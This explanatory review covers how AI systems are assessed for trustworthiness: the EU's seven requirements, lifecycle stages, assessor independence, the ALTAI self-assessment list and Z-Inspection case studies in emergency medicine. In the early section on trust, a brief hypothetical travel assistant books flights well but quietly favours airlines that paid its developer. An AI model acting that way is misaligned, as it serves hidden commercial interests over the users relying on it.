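# Assessing the trustworthiness of AI systems: lifecycle frameworks and the independence of assessors

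## What is assessed, at which stage, and by whom

Trustworthiness assessment examines whether people have good reason to rely on an AI system. It covers the system's safety, accuracy and fairness, its handling of personal data, how easily people can understand and overrule it, who answers for its errors, and its effects on society. Developers assess their own products, customers assess products they mean to buy, and outside firms, researchers and public bodies assess systems that belong to others. Much of the field's method comes from product testing and financial auditing, as does the problem of how far to believe an assessor who stands to gain from the result. On the strictest view, an assessment deserves belief only if the assessor has no conflict of interest. Whether that view holds up has to be tested against real cases.

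### Trust and trustworthiness

Lu, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Software Engineering for Responsible AI*, define trustworthiness as an AI system's ability to meet ethical principles, and trust as the user's subjective estimate of that ability. The estimate can be too low or too high. A nurse may ignore a good tool after one odd recommendation, or follow a bad tool because it is fast and sounds confident.

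Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues (2024), in *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, divide trust into competence trust, the belief that a system can do its job, and alignment trust, the belief that the system, or the company behind it, has the right commitments towards the user. A travel assistant that books flights well but favours airlines that have paid its developer could deserve competence trust but not alignment trust. Some philosophers object that people can only rely on a machine, not trust it, because a machine has no motives or commitments to betray. This dispute makes little difference to assessment in practice, because reliance needs good grounds too. But the objection does draw attention to the people who built the machine, who may or may not deserve trust.

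Gabriel and colleagues also note that the more evidence people have, the less they need to trust. An assessment supplies evidence, but most readers cannot check it, so in practice they shift their trust from the developer to the assessor.

### The model and the system around it

What is assessed is usually more than the software, as a hospital triage tool shows. *AI-Based Triage Decision Support*, an economic evaluation published in 2026, describes a tool used in American emergency departments. The nurse records a new patient's age, sex, vital signs, main complaint and active medical problems. From these, a machine-learning model estimates three probabilities: that the patient will die in hospital or need intensive care, that they will need emergency surgery, and that they will be admitted. The software uses these probabilities to recommend an urgency level from 1 (most urgent) to 5. It recommends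 level 1 or 2 if either of the first two probabilities passes a set threshold, and otherwise bases the level on the probability of admission. Within seconds, the nurse sees the recommended level, explained in plain language, and can accept or overrule it.

The model is the part of the AI system that produces the three probabilities. The system also includes the thresholds, the screen, the explanation, the nurse and the department's habits. Changing a threshold changes which patients go to the front of the queue, even if the model stays the same.

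An experiment on a similar task shows how much the rest of the system can matter. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave ten medical scenarios to 1,298 people in the UK and asked them what might be wrong and what to do about it, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some participants used a chatbot built on one of three large language models, while a control group used their usual methods, mostly internet search or their own knowledge. When given the scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, less often than the control group.

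Bean and colleagues traced part of the loss to the conversations between users and models. In 16 of the 30 transcripts they read closely, the user's first message left out information the model needed. The models still mentioned a relevant condition in roughly two thirds to three quarters of conversations, but users often left it out of their final answer. Neither exam-style benchmarks nor simulated patients predicted these failures.

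The three models date from 2024 and much stronger ones have replaced them, so the figures are out of date, but newer models still have the problem. *CARE-Bench* (Hua, Na and Ayubcha, 2026) tested 11 models on cases in which a patient's information arrives gradually, as it does in practice. The models asked for more information at only 33.5% of the turns where they should have, even with a prompt to guide them. A test that presents the whole case at once cannot detect this fault.

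### Seven requirements

Public discussion of untrustworthy AI often centres on bias. Fairness is one item on a longer list in the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), which a group of outside experts wrote after a public consultation that drew more than 500 comments. The experts held that trustworthy AI should be lawful, ethical and robust, and they set out seven requirements:

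1. Human agency and oversight: people can make informed decisions, and someone can supervise the system and step in.
2. Technical robustness and safety: the system is accurate, reliable, reproducible and secure, with a fallback plan for when something goes wrong.
3. Privacy and data governance: the organisation protects personal data, looks after its quality and controls who may use it.
4. Transparency: people know they are dealing with an AI system, know its limits, and can get an explanation that suits them.
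5. Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness: the system avoids unfair bias and is accessible to everyone, and its makers involve the people it affects.
6. Societal and environmental well-being: the system benefits people generally, future generations included, and its makers consider its effects on the environment.
7. Accountability: someone answers for the outcomes, auditors can examine the algorithms, data and design, and people who suffer harm can get redress.

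The same experts later turned the list into a self-assessment checklist, ALTAI, and several other frameworks build on it.

The requirements can conflict. To check whether a triage tool underestimates the urgency of patients from some ethnic group, an assessor needs records of ethnicity, which a strict privacy policy might forbid the hospital to keep. Lu and colleagues interviewed 21 scientists and engineers at a research institute about a similar Australian list of eight principles. Several raised such trade-offs but had few suggestions for resolving them. Reliability and safety came up in 19 of the interviews and fairness in 10.

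Most of the seven requirements are also too general to test as they stand. Lu and colleagues found that project teams tended to omit such requirements or state them as broad aims that nobody could verify. Before anyone can check a triage tool for "robustness", someone has to decide what error rate is tolerable, for which patients, and under what conditions.

### Five stages

Writers commonly divide an AI system's lifecycle into design, development, deployment, monitoring and decommissioning. Each stage provides evidence that the others lack. The triage tool can illustrate all five.

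At the design stage, the hospital can still easily ask whether it wants a tool at all, since another nurse might help waiting patients more. This is also the time to define a serious mistake, because a vendor who picks the definition after seeing the results could pick one that makes the tool look safer. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, a systematic review from October 2026, found rates of under-triage (rating a patient as less urgent than they are) from 2% in one study to 17.2% in another. The reviewers suggest that the lower figure may partly reflect a stricter definition, which counted only errors that could do harm.

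During development, an assessor can use past records that the developers kept out of training to test whether a trained model misses more heart attacks in women than in men. No patient is yet at risk, so a bad result causes only a delay.

Assessment at deployment tests whether the tool works in a particular hospital, with its own nurses and patients, because success elsewhere is weak evidence that it will. According to *An Integrative Review of Automation Integration in Emergency Nursing Practice*, research in Lebanon found that triage systems adapted from international models needed extensive changes to suit local diseases, language and ways of describing illness before they were accurate enough to use.

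Monitoring in the months and years afterwards checks whether the tool has become worse since the hospital approved it. No test before launch could have settled this, because the causes can arise later. The vendor may have updated the model, a new virus may have changed the mix of patients, or nurses may have stopped questioning the recommendations.

Decommissioning gets the least attention of the five stages. When the hospital switches the tool off, it must find out whether the nurses can still triage well without it, since Gabriel and colleagues point out that people who rely on an AI assistant may lose skills. The hospital must also find out which other systems depended on the tool's output and decide what to do with its logs.

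In practice, a single early check often has to cover the whole lifecycle. Lu and colleagues described the usual approach among their interviewees as a "done-once-and-forget type of risk assessment". Their sample came from one institute in 2021, so the finding may not hold for the industry today. The appeal of this approach is still understandable, since an early check produces a document, while continuous monitoring mostly adds costs.

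### Who does the assessing

ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), a joint publication of two international standards bodies, provides the standard vocabulary for assessing products and services of every kind. It has three categories, based on the assessor's relation to what is being assessed.

In a first-party assessment, or self-assessment, an organisation assesses itself or something it provides. A vendor that hires a consultant but controls the work is still assessing itself. Self-assessors know the system best and can start earliest. But Gabriel and colleagues argue that developers have commercial goals that compete with being candid, may have legitimate reasons to keep some information secret, and face few consequences if they break their own commitments.

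Second-party assessment is done by a person or organization with a user's interest in the system, such as a hospital that tests a triage tool before buying it. ISO/IEC also count consumer groups and some regulators as second parties, because they represent users. Unlike the vendor, a customer has a motive to find faults. But the customer's interests can differ from those of the people affected. For example, a hospital may want shorter queues, while a patient with an unusual heart attack wants the tool to catch it.

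Third-party assessment requires an assessor who is independent of the provider and has no interest in the system as a user. The definition does not restrict who pays the assessor, so a testing firm whose fee is paid entirely by the provider can count as a third party if the provider does not control it.

Writers on AI often use four other terms interchangeably, although they mean different things. Assessment is the general term for finding out whether a system meets a set of requirements. An audit is a more formal assessment, in which the auditor gathers information and judges it objectively against requirements set in advance. Certification follows a successful assessment and is a third party's written statement that the product, process or organisation meets the requirements. (When a company makes the same statement about itself, the proper term is a declaration.) In accreditation, an authoritative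 body attests that a testing or certification firm works competently, impartially and consistently.

A certificate covers only the requirements and scope it names, and according to ISO/IEC, it carries no legal guarantee by itself. It can also become outdated, so many schemes include surveillance, meaning repeated checks to keep the certificate valid.

### Independence and its threats

ISO/IEC defines impartiality as objectivity about the outcome of an assessment, and independence as freedom from another organisation's control or authority. An assessor can have one without the other. A hospital's safety officer may judge a triage tool impartially while depending on the hospital for a salary. A university laboratory developing a rival tool is independent of the vendor but may not be impartial, because it would benefit if the vendor failed.

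For AI assessment, independence is more usefully defined as freedom from both control by and dependence on the assessed organisation, in fact and in appearance. Freedom from control alone is too narrow a definition, because a firm that answers to nobody can still go bankrupt if its one large client leaves. A conflict of interest is any tie or incentive that could bias the assessor's judgement, whether or not it does.

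Accountants have worked on these problems for longer than anyone in AI. In the current edition of its code of ethics, the International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants (IESBA, 2025) sorts threats to an accountant's objectivity and other professional duties into five categories. The examples below apply these categories to the triage tool.

| Threat | What it is | Example with an AI system |
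|---|---|---|
| Self-interest | A financial or other interest sways the assessor's judgement | A testing firm hopes the vendor will hire it again next year |
| Self-review | Assessors judge their own earlier work, or a colleague's, too kindly | The data scientist who chose the urgency thresholds later reports on whether they are safe |
| Advocacy | The assessor has promoted the client's position and can no longer be objective about it | A consultant who pitched the tool to hospital boards then writes its safety report |
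| Familiarity | A long or close relationship makes the assessor too sympathetic or too accepting | An evaluator who has worked beside the developers for years takes their word on how they cleaned the data |
| Intimidation | Real or perceived pressure deters the assessor from acting objectively | The vendor hints that a harsh report will end the assessor's access to the model |

One arrangement can create several threats at once. An evaluator who works for years inside an AI company, on a contract the company can end, faces at least the self-interest, familiarity and intimidation threats.

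An assessor's independence matters even if the assessor is honest, partly because bias need not be conscious. IESBA lists confirmation bias among the tendencies that distort professional judgement: people give more weight to information that fits what they already believe. Testing an AI system involves many small decisions about which cases to try, which failures to dismiss as flukes and when to stop looking. An assessor who would like the tool to pass can favour it slightly in each decision without lying.

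Readers cannot see into an assessor's mind, so IESBA divides independence into two parts. Independence of mind is actual freedom from influences that compromise judgement. Independence in appearance is the absence of circumstances that would lead "a reasonable and informed third party" to conclude that the assessor's objectivity had suffered. A hypothetical example shows why appearance matters. Suppose 80% of triage tools are safe, and a careful assessor passes every safe tool and one in ten unsafe ones. A pass then raises the probability that a tool is safe from 80% to about 98%. If readers believe that half of all assessors with a financial tie to the vendor would pass anything, a pass from an assessor with such a tie raises the probability only to about 88%. That is less than half the increase, even when the assessor was careful. A failure remains as informative as before, because only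 careful assessors fail tools in this example.

The third reason is that honest experts differ in how strict they are, and a vendor who is free to choose among them can choose the most lenient. Assessments across the market may then be biased towards approval even if every report is sincere.

Even so, accountants do not generally treat every threat to independence as disqualifying. Under IESBA's framework, the accountant asks whether a reasonable and informed outsider would consider the threat to be at an acceptable level. If not, the accountant must remove its cause, apply safeguards that reduce it, or turn down the work. This rule is more forgiving than the strict answer, and probably necessary in a field where the people who best understand a system have often worked for, or with, the company that built it. An assessor who had no tie to any triage vendor but knew nothing about emergency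 medicine would pass every test of independence and could easily miss the heart attacks.

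## ALTAI: the European Union's self-assessment list

The European Union's Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (ALTAI) is a questionnaire that an organisation fills in about its own AI system, and nobody outside the organisation has to see the answers.

### From guidelines to questions

ALTAI comes from the 52 experts who wrote the 2019 ethics guidelines and their seven requirements. The European Commission had convened them in June 2018 as its High-Level Expert Group on AI. Their guidelines included a draft list of questions, which the Commission piloted from June to December 2019 through online questionnaires, fifty in-depth interviews with companies and an open call for comments. According to the group's website *The Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, the experts responded by shortening the list, cutting overlapping questions, letting users skip some questions depending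 on earlier answers, and separating legal duties from recommendations. They published the final version on 17 July 2020 as *The Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI) for self assessment*.

*From P4 medicine to P5 medicine*, an article on AI in hospitals, counts 63 questions in ALTAI, many with follow-ups. Most can be answered yes or no, but the article argues that designers should also justify why they chose one safeguard over another. The High-Level Expert Group on AI recommends that the questions be answered by a mixed team of, for example, designers, data scientists, lawyers, purchasing staff, managers and the people who will use the system. The team may include outsiders but does not have to. It should first check how the system affects fundamental rights, such as protection from discrimination. It may then leave out questions that do not fit and add its own.

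A research centre in Cork built a web version of the list. Radclyffe, Ribeiro and Wortham (2023) explain in *The assessment list for trustworthy artificial intelligence* that users choose from set options or type in text, and get back recommendations and a spider diagram that shows a score for each of the seven requirements. Users also rate their system on each requirement, from 0 ("non-existing") to 4 ("fully adequate"). The tool's makers have not published how it calculates the scores from the answers.

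It is unclear even whether a high ALTAI score is good or bad. *ALTAI Tool for Assessing AI-Based Technologies* (Rajamäki, Gioulekas and colleagues, 2023) reports that high scores go with many recommendations, which would make a high score a bad sign. *Augmented intelligence with voice assistance and automated machine learning in Industry 5.0* treats its factory voice assistant's high scores as good news, and blames limitations of the tool for the lack of recommendations on the two lowest-scoring requirements. On the first paper's account, that lack would be expected, because a low score means there is little to fix. Yet the first paper also calls technical robustness its worst result, although two of its three projects received no recommendations on it. Because users can read the diagram in opposite ways, it is weak evidence of trustworthiness.

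### Four questions about an emergency brake

In *Exploring the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI*, Borg, Bronson and colleagues (2021) worked through the whole list for SMIRK, an open-source research prototype that brakes a car to avoid hitting pedestrians. When radar shows that the car is less than four seconds from hitting something, SMIRK passes a camera image to a neural network and brakes if the network detects a pedestrian. If the image looks too unlike the network's training data, a separate component called the "safety cage" rejects it, and SMIRK asks the driver to take over. The researchers invented a supplier for SMIRK, "Company X", so that they could also answer questions about staff and procedures.

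One question under human oversight is whether the developers provided a "stop button" or another way to abort an operation safely. SMIRK has none for its split-second decisions. Borg and colleagues concluded that this makes it crucial to train Company X's developers in oversight. The answer is useful because it shows that nobody can override mistaken braking as it happens, but it doesn't show that training makes up for this. The developers are not in the car, and the first two planned versions of SMIRK would not send them any data from the road.

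Under technical robustness, the experts ask whether developers defined "risks, risk metrics and risk levels". The SMIRK team had held a workshop on hazards and concluded that false alarms were the main danger. A driver can still brake for a pedestrian whom SMIRK misses, but sudden braking for no reason can cause a rear-end collision. This ranking is reasonable, though it places the danger to pedestrians lower. Answering "yes" shows that the team ranked the risks, but not whether it ranked them well.

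Another robustness question is about what happens when the system has low confidence in a result. Borg and colleagues could point to the safety cage and the handover to the driver, which establish that the design has a fallback. Only testing could show how often the cage rejects a clear image or accepts a misleading one. A "yes" also doesn't show that a driver who has to take over has less than four seconds to do it, because SMIRK uses the camera only when a collision is less than four seconds away.

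The first question in the environmental section is "Are there potential negative impacts of the AI system on the environment?" Borg and colleagues marked it as not applicable, along with every other question on societal and environmental well-being, because a driver-assistance system has only marginal and indirect effects on them. That is fair for a prototype, but the next question covers energy use and carbon emissions, and the most advanced planned version of SMIRK would retrain a neural network in every car every night. A supplier could estimate how much electricity that would take. In a self-assessment, however, the assessor decides which questions apply, and no one else can overrule that decision.

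Borg and colleagues concluded that SMIRK could comply with ALTAI, mostly through existing safety and security certification for cars. Part of their case rests on measures they invented for the fictional Company X, such as fairness training for all employees and a data protection officer. They are open about this, and the exercise was meant to guide the design. Still, it exposes a weakness of the format, because readers can't tell an invented company's answers from a real one's without supporting documents. *Ethical Considerations on Artificial Intelligence, Health and Health Care* suggests what those documents might include for a medical system, such as user training materials, reports from testers who tried to attack the system, and a formal assessment of the risks to personal data. A later assessor could use them to check the answers.

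### What other projects found

Rajamäki and colleagues tried the web tool on three pilots in SHAPES, a European project on technology for people over 60. The pilots covered home monitoring for people with cognitive decline, physical rehabilitation at home, and remote health checks for people with chronic diseases who travel. One leader per pilot filled in the questionnaire, and the team then discussed the results with developers, researchers and care providers in workshops. Participants found the tool easy to use, but its recommendations were long, repetitive and difficult to understand, with 43 on fairness alone. The team eventually wrote its own list.

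In *Clinical AI is Not (Yet) Trustworthy-But It Could Be* (2026), Saad, Dias and colleagues describe using ALTAI in AI-PROGNOSIS, a project that builds models to estimate a person's risk of Parkinson's disease and predict its progression. Ten of the project's developers and data scientists rated the importance of each ALTAI topic, and the researchers converted the ratings to a scale with a maximum of 10. The top group of topics, which included accuracy, privacy and reliability, scored between 7.1 and 8.4. Effects on work and skills scored 4.8, and effects on society and democracy 4.7. Environmental well-being scored zero because the respondents considered it unrelated to the project, yet the same article lists the energy used to train models as one of the project's sustainability concerns.

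Saad and colleagues acknowledge that the sample was tiny and included no patients or doctors. But the result resembles that of the SMIRK exercise, where technical people also gave least attention to effects that fall mainly on people outside the project. This need not be dishonest, since developers spend their days on accuracy and may see democracy or carbon emissions as someone else's job. The web tool did better in one respect, since it advised all three SHAPES pilots to reduce their environmental impact.

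AI-PROGNOSIS also faced the conflict between fairness and privacy. A full check for bias would have needed data on ethnicity, but data protection law and ethics reviews prohibited or discouraged collecting it. A questionnaire can reveal such a conflict but cannot supply the missing data. ALTAI includes a question on whether the organisation documents its trade-offs.

Saad and colleagues do credit the list with getting the team to talk early about fallback plans, accessibility and the ethics of giving people a probability of disease. Stahl and Leach (2022) reached a similar view in *Assessing the ethical and social concerns of artificial intelligence in neuroinformatics research*, after applying a version of ALTAI to the Human Brain Project, a large neuroscience programme. They found that an early assessment can help a project identify and address ethical problems, but is most likely to succeed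 when combined with other approaches.

There is some evidence that ALTAI starts useful conversations, but much less on whether people answer it accurately. Borg, Rajamäki, Saad and their colleagues did not compare the answers with an outside assessor's findings or with how the systems later performed. All three groups also had ties to the projects they wrote about, which means much of the evidence on self-assessment is not independent.

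Reviews classify ALTAI differently. *Ethical AI Governance* (McCormack and Bendechache, 2024) draws on 34 core papers to sort evaluation methods for trustworthy AI into four groups: untested conceptual frameworks that lack detail, manual questionnaires, automated tests, and combinations of manual and automated steps. It puts ALTAI among the questionnaires, while *Bridging Ethical Principles and Algorithmic Methods* (2025) puts it among theoretical tools. Both labels make sense, since anyone can fill in the list but it measures nothing. McCormack and Bendechache note that questionnaires can cover many requirements at once, but take a lot of time and are hard to complete when a team knows little about data that came from elsewhere. Automated tests are more consistent, but they need agreed metrics. Several exist for fairness, but many other aspects of trustworthiness have none, and a questionnaire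 may be the only method available for those.

### Objections, and a reply

Critics often complain that ALTAI has no pass mark. *A Comprehensive Survey and Classification of Evaluation Criteria for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reports criticism that the list gives no criterion for assessment and leaves businesses to assess themselves. A company can truthfully answer that it monitors accuracy whether its system is right 99% of the time or 60%. It also has to choose its own definition of fairness, and Borg and colleagues objected that the list offers no options. The company could choose a definition that its system already meets.

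The scores also do not reflect how dangerous a system is. Radclyffe and colleagues compare software that allocates seats on an aeroplane with software that helps fly it. The two need very different levels of control, but ALTAI does not account for this. The preliminary check on fundamental rights does not count towards the score either, so a system that failed it could still have a favourable diagram.

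The lack of any outside check is more serious. Radclyffe and colleagues note that ALTAI departs from the auditing norm that "one does not mark one's own homework". They still see a benefit for companies, because if a system with a strong score fails, its maker can say that it did everything anyone could reasonably expect. This defence would carry some weight if an outsider had verified the score. Without verification, it gives companies a reason to score themselves generously, especially those that expect trouble. The expert group does not guarantee that a system assessed with the list meets the seven requirements. The assessment also does not lead to a formal certificate, as BioDiritto points out in *Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI) for self-assessment* (2020).

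Answers can also go out of date. The experts anticipated this and ask whether the organisation has a way to tell when a change to the system calls for a new review. But a completed questionnaire describes the system at one moment. Borg and colleagues warn that retraining a neural network on a few additional images can make its predictions inaccurate on other inputs. If SMIRK were retrained every night, an answer about its accuracy could be wrong the next day. Borg and colleagues also found that ALTAI often reads like a checklist for a finished product, and recommended separate versions for the concept, development and operation stages.

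Defenders can reply that most of these objections treat ALTAI as a test, which it was never meant to be. The expert group called it an "initial approach" to evaluation and said its questions aim at "encouraging thoughtful reflection". Saad and colleagues likewise describe it as "a starting scaffold rather than an endpoint".

This reply is good but limited. A team that wants to find flaws before launch gains nothing by fooling itself, and at the design stage hardly anyone else knows enough to answer the questions. A pass mark might even do harm by tempting the team to write what looks good. A conflict of interest matters less when the assessor is the only reader, but it can still influence which questions the team dismisses as irrelevant.

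The reply fails once a company shows its diagram to customers or regulators as proof of trustworthiness, because they cannot tell a careful self-assessment from a flattering one. The experts appear to have recognised that outsiders would sometimes need more than a self-assessment, since they also ask whether independent third parties can audit the system. Their glossary states that an AI ethics review board should avoid conflicts of interest, but they set no such condition for the people who fill in the list.

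### The list in 2026

In July 2026, the European Commission's web page *Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI)* still offered the 2020 version. The expert group had disbanded by 2023, so any revision would need new authors. Other projects have built on the list or produced alternatives. *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in the energy sector* (2024) describes a shortened version for a "quick scan", which the European project AI4EU developed mainly for applications in its own catalogue. *TAI Scan Tool* (2025) presents a self-assessment tool that requires minimal input and uses a language model that looks up relevant documents. According to Stahl and Leach, the Horizon Europe programme has incorporated ALTAI into the ethics self-assessment for its projects.

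The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, sets legal requirements for high-risk AI systems in several areas that ALTAI covers, including human oversight, robustness and transparency. Saad and colleagues suggest that organisations use ALTAI early in a project to prepare for the Act, because the records ALTAI prompts them to keep on data, oversight and risk can go into the technical documentation the Act requires.

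## Z-Inspection: assessment by an unpaid team of outside experts

Z-Inspection is a process in which unpaid specialists from several professions examine an AI system together with the organisation that builds or uses it. In *Z-Inspection®*, Zicari, Brodersen and colleagues (2021) present it as a way to apply the EU's 2019 guidelines to real systems in medicine, business and government. ALTAI is based on the same guidelines, but Z-Inspection (2024), an overview from the initiative that runs the process, criticises ALTAI for not validating claims or allowing for change over time.

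Computer scientists at Goethe University Frankfurt began the work in late 2018. Their first case was a medical device that predicts the risk of heart disease from the heart's electrical signals. They could judge the technology, but not the medicine or the ethics, so they asked doctors, lawyers and philosophers for help. They then needed a procedure to keep such a mixed group focused.

The procedure has three phases: set-up, assess and resolve. It checks a system against the EU's seven requirements and two more that the founders added. The added requirements are that the institutions and markets around the system respect the values of modern Western democracy, and that the system does not help to concentrate power. Neither plays a visible part in the two assessments described below, which sort their findings under the original seven.

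### Set-up: who takes part, and on what terms

Before anyone examines the system, the team and the owner (the organisation responsible for developing or deploying it) establish who asked for the assessment, what will happen to the results, whether anyone important is missing from the process, and whether a different team might repeat the assessment later. They also agree on how to protect the owner's trade secrets, which can involve non-disclosure agreements and limits on what the team may publish.

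The team then checks for conflicts of interest. In an early description, Frankfurt Big Data Lab's *Z-inspection*, the inspection could not go ahead if an inspector had a conflict of interest with the organisation under examination, or if the team failed a check for bias. A tie to a company whose testing tools the team planned to use only restricted the use of those tools. This last rule was relevant to the lab's own team, because two of its eleven listed members worked at Intel and IBM, which both make AI software.

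The initiative later added rules about money and vendors:

- Members receive no pay for an assessment. They do it as part of their research or in their own time.
- Neither the members nor the initiative accept money from the system's owners.
- If an outside vendor designed, built or runs all or part of the system, the vendor cannot join the team.
- The owners must declare that they have no involvement with the vendor that could create a conflict of interest.
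- In some cases, the owners also agree to be the only channel between the team and the vendor, so that the two never communicate directly.

The vendor rules came from an assessment of a product already on sale. The team decided that the product's developers had too much at stake, in sales and trade secrets, to help judge it.

If a conflict of interest comes to light partway through, the team records it and tells whoever requested the inspection. This is weaker than a no-go rule, especially since the requester is usually the system's owner, who may have little reason to object to a friendly inspector. Outsiders have to rely on what the team publishes.

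The choice of experts comes next. The initiative found that teams of 10 to 20 work best, and its model team has 15 members: a leader, a note-taker, three specialists in the field where the system operates, three technical experts, two ethicists, two lawyers, one person representing the users, and two representing the owners. The team tries not to add people later, because newcomers can upset the balance of viewpoints. Finally, the team sets the boundaries of the assessment, which always include some of the system's surroundings, such as the staff who use it and the institution they work for.

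### Assess: from scenarios to a list of issues

The assess phase starts with socio-technical scenarios, which are written accounts of how people use the system in its real setting, who is involved and what each of them expects from it. The owners present the system in workshops, and the experts question them.

The team depends heavily on the owners at this point but is wary of them, because in its experience owners tended to control the account of how their system would affect people, even when they knew little about its wider effects. The team therefore keeps the owners' information separate from its own and asks for claims precise enough to check. It organises these claims with a method from safety engineering called Claims, Arguments and Evidence. "The triage tool is fair" is too vague, so the hospital would have to replace it with something like "the tool misses no more heart attacks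 in women than in men", supply test results, and explain why they support the claim.

The experts then split into working groups by profession. Each group independently writes a report on the problems it sees, then revises it after the whole team has commented. Working separately stops one confident speaker from steering everyone. It also lets each profession describe a problem in its own terms, which the initiative calls an open vocabulary.

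Many of the problems are conflicts between two things worth having. To help members with no training in ethics recognise them, the team uses a catalogue of eight common tensions from the Nuffield Foundation, a British charity:

- accuracy and fairness
- accuracy and explainability
- privacy and transparency
- quality of services and privacy
- personalisation and solidarity
- convenience and dignity
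- efficiency and safety or sustainability
- satisfying preferences and equality

Members can describe other tensions in their own words.

In the next step, mapping, each group assigns its issues to the EU's four ethical principles and seven requirements. A few members from across the groups then merge the lists. Having to use these fixed categories forces a large team to finish. In the Copenhagen case described below, the experts found issues easily and reported that "the challenge was to stop responding". They admit that the standard categories lose some ethical nuance.

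The last task is to verify the owners' claims, and what the team learns can send it back to revise the list of issues.

### Resolve: three kinds of dilemma

In the resolve phase, the team makes recommendations based on how far each tension can be resolved. A true dilemma would arise in any AI system built for the same problem. The owners cannot remove it, so the team advises them to choose openly and explain their choice. A dilemma in practice comes from the features of the particular system, and the owners may be able to reduce it, for instance by collecting more data or testing the model further. In a false dilemma, a known technique satisfies both sides, so the team recommends that technique.

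The process can start at any stage of the lifecycle. During design, the experts advise the owners on what to build. During development, they can specify tests, such as a check for a particular bias. At deployment, a buyer can make the assessment part of its acceptance test. After deployment, the team may recommend repeated checks, which it calls ethical maintenance. When the owners retire the system, the logs of earlier assessments can help in designing its replacement.

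### A cardiac arrest detector in Copenhagen

The fullest published example is an assessment of software that analyzes emergency (112) calls in Copenhagen. Dispatchers there miss about a quarter of the cardiac arrests that happen outside hospital, so they never tell those callers to start chest compressions. Each minute without compressions cuts the chance of survival by roughly 10%. Dispatchers get little practice because cardiac arrests account for only about 1% of calls, or 10 to 20 a year for each dispatcher.

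Researchers at the city's emergency medical service had a start-up build a system to help. One model turns the conversation into text, and another estimates from the text whether the patient's heart has stopped. If cardiac arrest seems likely, an alert appears on the dispatcher's screen, which the dispatcher can follow or ignore. The developers made the system disregard background noise, because passing buses and scraping chairs sounded too much like a dying person's gasps. The service began using it in autumn 2020.

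*On Assessing Trustworthy AI in Healthcare* (Zicari, Brusseau and colleagues, 2021) describes the assessment, in which about 30 people took part. They first gathered evidence on whether the system worked, which came from two studies by its owners. In the first, the owners ran the system on recordings of 108,607 calls from 2014, including 918 cardiac arrests. It recognized more of the arrests than the dispatchers had and was faster, with a median time of 44 seconds compared with 54. By the 10% rule, a ten-second lead improves survival by less than 2%, but in some calls the system was minutes ahead. It also gave more false alarms, and was right 20.9% of the time when it reported a cardiac arrest, compared with 33.0% for dispatchers.

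The second study, *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021), was a randomised trial on 5,242 live calls. It was published when the system was already in use. The model again detected more arrests than dispatchers did on their own, but dispatchers who saw its alerts did not recognise significantly more arrests than those who did not see them.

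Four working groups, covering ethics, law, healthcare and machine learning, analysed the system, and the team merged their findings into ten issues.

| Issue | The team's concern | EU requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Dispatcher's choice | It is unclear whether the system advises dispatchers or directs them | Human agency and oversight |
| Consent | The researchers obtained written consent from dispatchers only, and an ethics committee waived the need for approval | Human agency and oversight |
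| Harm from errors | The system raises more false alarms than dispatchers do | Technical robustness and safety |
| Cyberattacks | The model may have security weaknesses | Technical robustness and safety |
| Legal status | It is unclear whether the system is a medical device, and whether the authorities checked its safety well enough | Technical robustness and safety |
| Personal data | It is unclear who can see information that identifies callers | Privacy and data governance |
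| No explanations | Dispatchers cannot tell why an alert appears | Transparency |
| Training data | The recordings may cover too few languages, accents and voices | Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness |
| Trial design | The trials lacked a diverse group of patients and dispatchers | Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness |
| Usefulness | The system did not significantly improve dispatchers' recognition of cardiac arrests | Societal and environmental well-being |

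The first issue led to the hardest question, whether dispatchers should be free to ignore an alert. Some of the experts reasoned that requiring dispatchers to act on every alert would save lives, because the model detects more cardiac arrests than dispatchers do. But only about one in five of its alerts in the trial was correct, so the requirement would also send ambulances to many people whose hearts were beating, and other patients might wait longer. The team classed this conflict between human control and accuracy as a true dilemma.

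On fairness, the experts learned in a workshop that the system missed more cardiac arrests when callers spoke no Danish or had a heavy dialect. Dispatchers often speak English or German, but the system's training data was all Danish. The team recommended that the owners either retrain the system on more representative calls or have it warn dispatchers when a call is unlike its training data.

The team also recommended that the owners explain the system's predictions to dispatchers, involve patients and callers in its redesign, study how the dispatchers' questions affect its accuracy, and ask the authorities whether the system, which had no medical device certification, needs it.

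These findings are useful, and several go well beyond what a questionnaire would probably produce, but the analysis also has weak points. Of the nine tensions on the final list, the team called eight true dilemmas, one a dilemma in practice and none a false dilemma. One of the eight is the conflict between fairness and average accuracy, which the team attributes to bias in the training data. By the team's own definition, this looks more like a dilemma in practice, since better data could make the system both fairer and more accurate. The label matters because owners who believe they face a true dilemma may only explain the trade-off when they could fix it.

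The analysis of the failed trial is weaker. Zicari and colleagues first offer distrust among dispatchers as one of several untested hypotheses. Others are that dispatchers did not notice the alert or were tired of false alarms. Their first recommendation, however, treats distrust as a finding of the trial and as the reason to add explanations. If the cause was false alarms, explanations may not help much. In the same recommendation, they suggest that an explanation could point to tone of voice or breathing sounds, although the model that raises the alert processes only text.

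The paper also leaves verifying the claims, the last task of the assess phase, to a later publication and calls its recommendations preliminary. The paper is therefore better evidence that the process can find good questions than that the process can answer them.

### The lung score in Brescia

The initiative's largest assessment concerned BS-Net, a system that scores lung damage in chest X-rays of COVID-19 patients. Engineers and radiologists at the University of Brescia built it during the first wave of the pandemic to relieve overworked doctors. It divides the lungs into six zones and gives each a score from 0 (no abnormality) to 3. A public hospital in the city has used it experimentally since December 2020.

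*Assessing Trustworthy AI in Times of COVID-19* (Allahabadi, Amann and colleagues, 2022) describes a team of more than 50 experts, though the Z-Inspection initiative later put the number at more than 40. The experts formed eight working groups and found over 50 issues.

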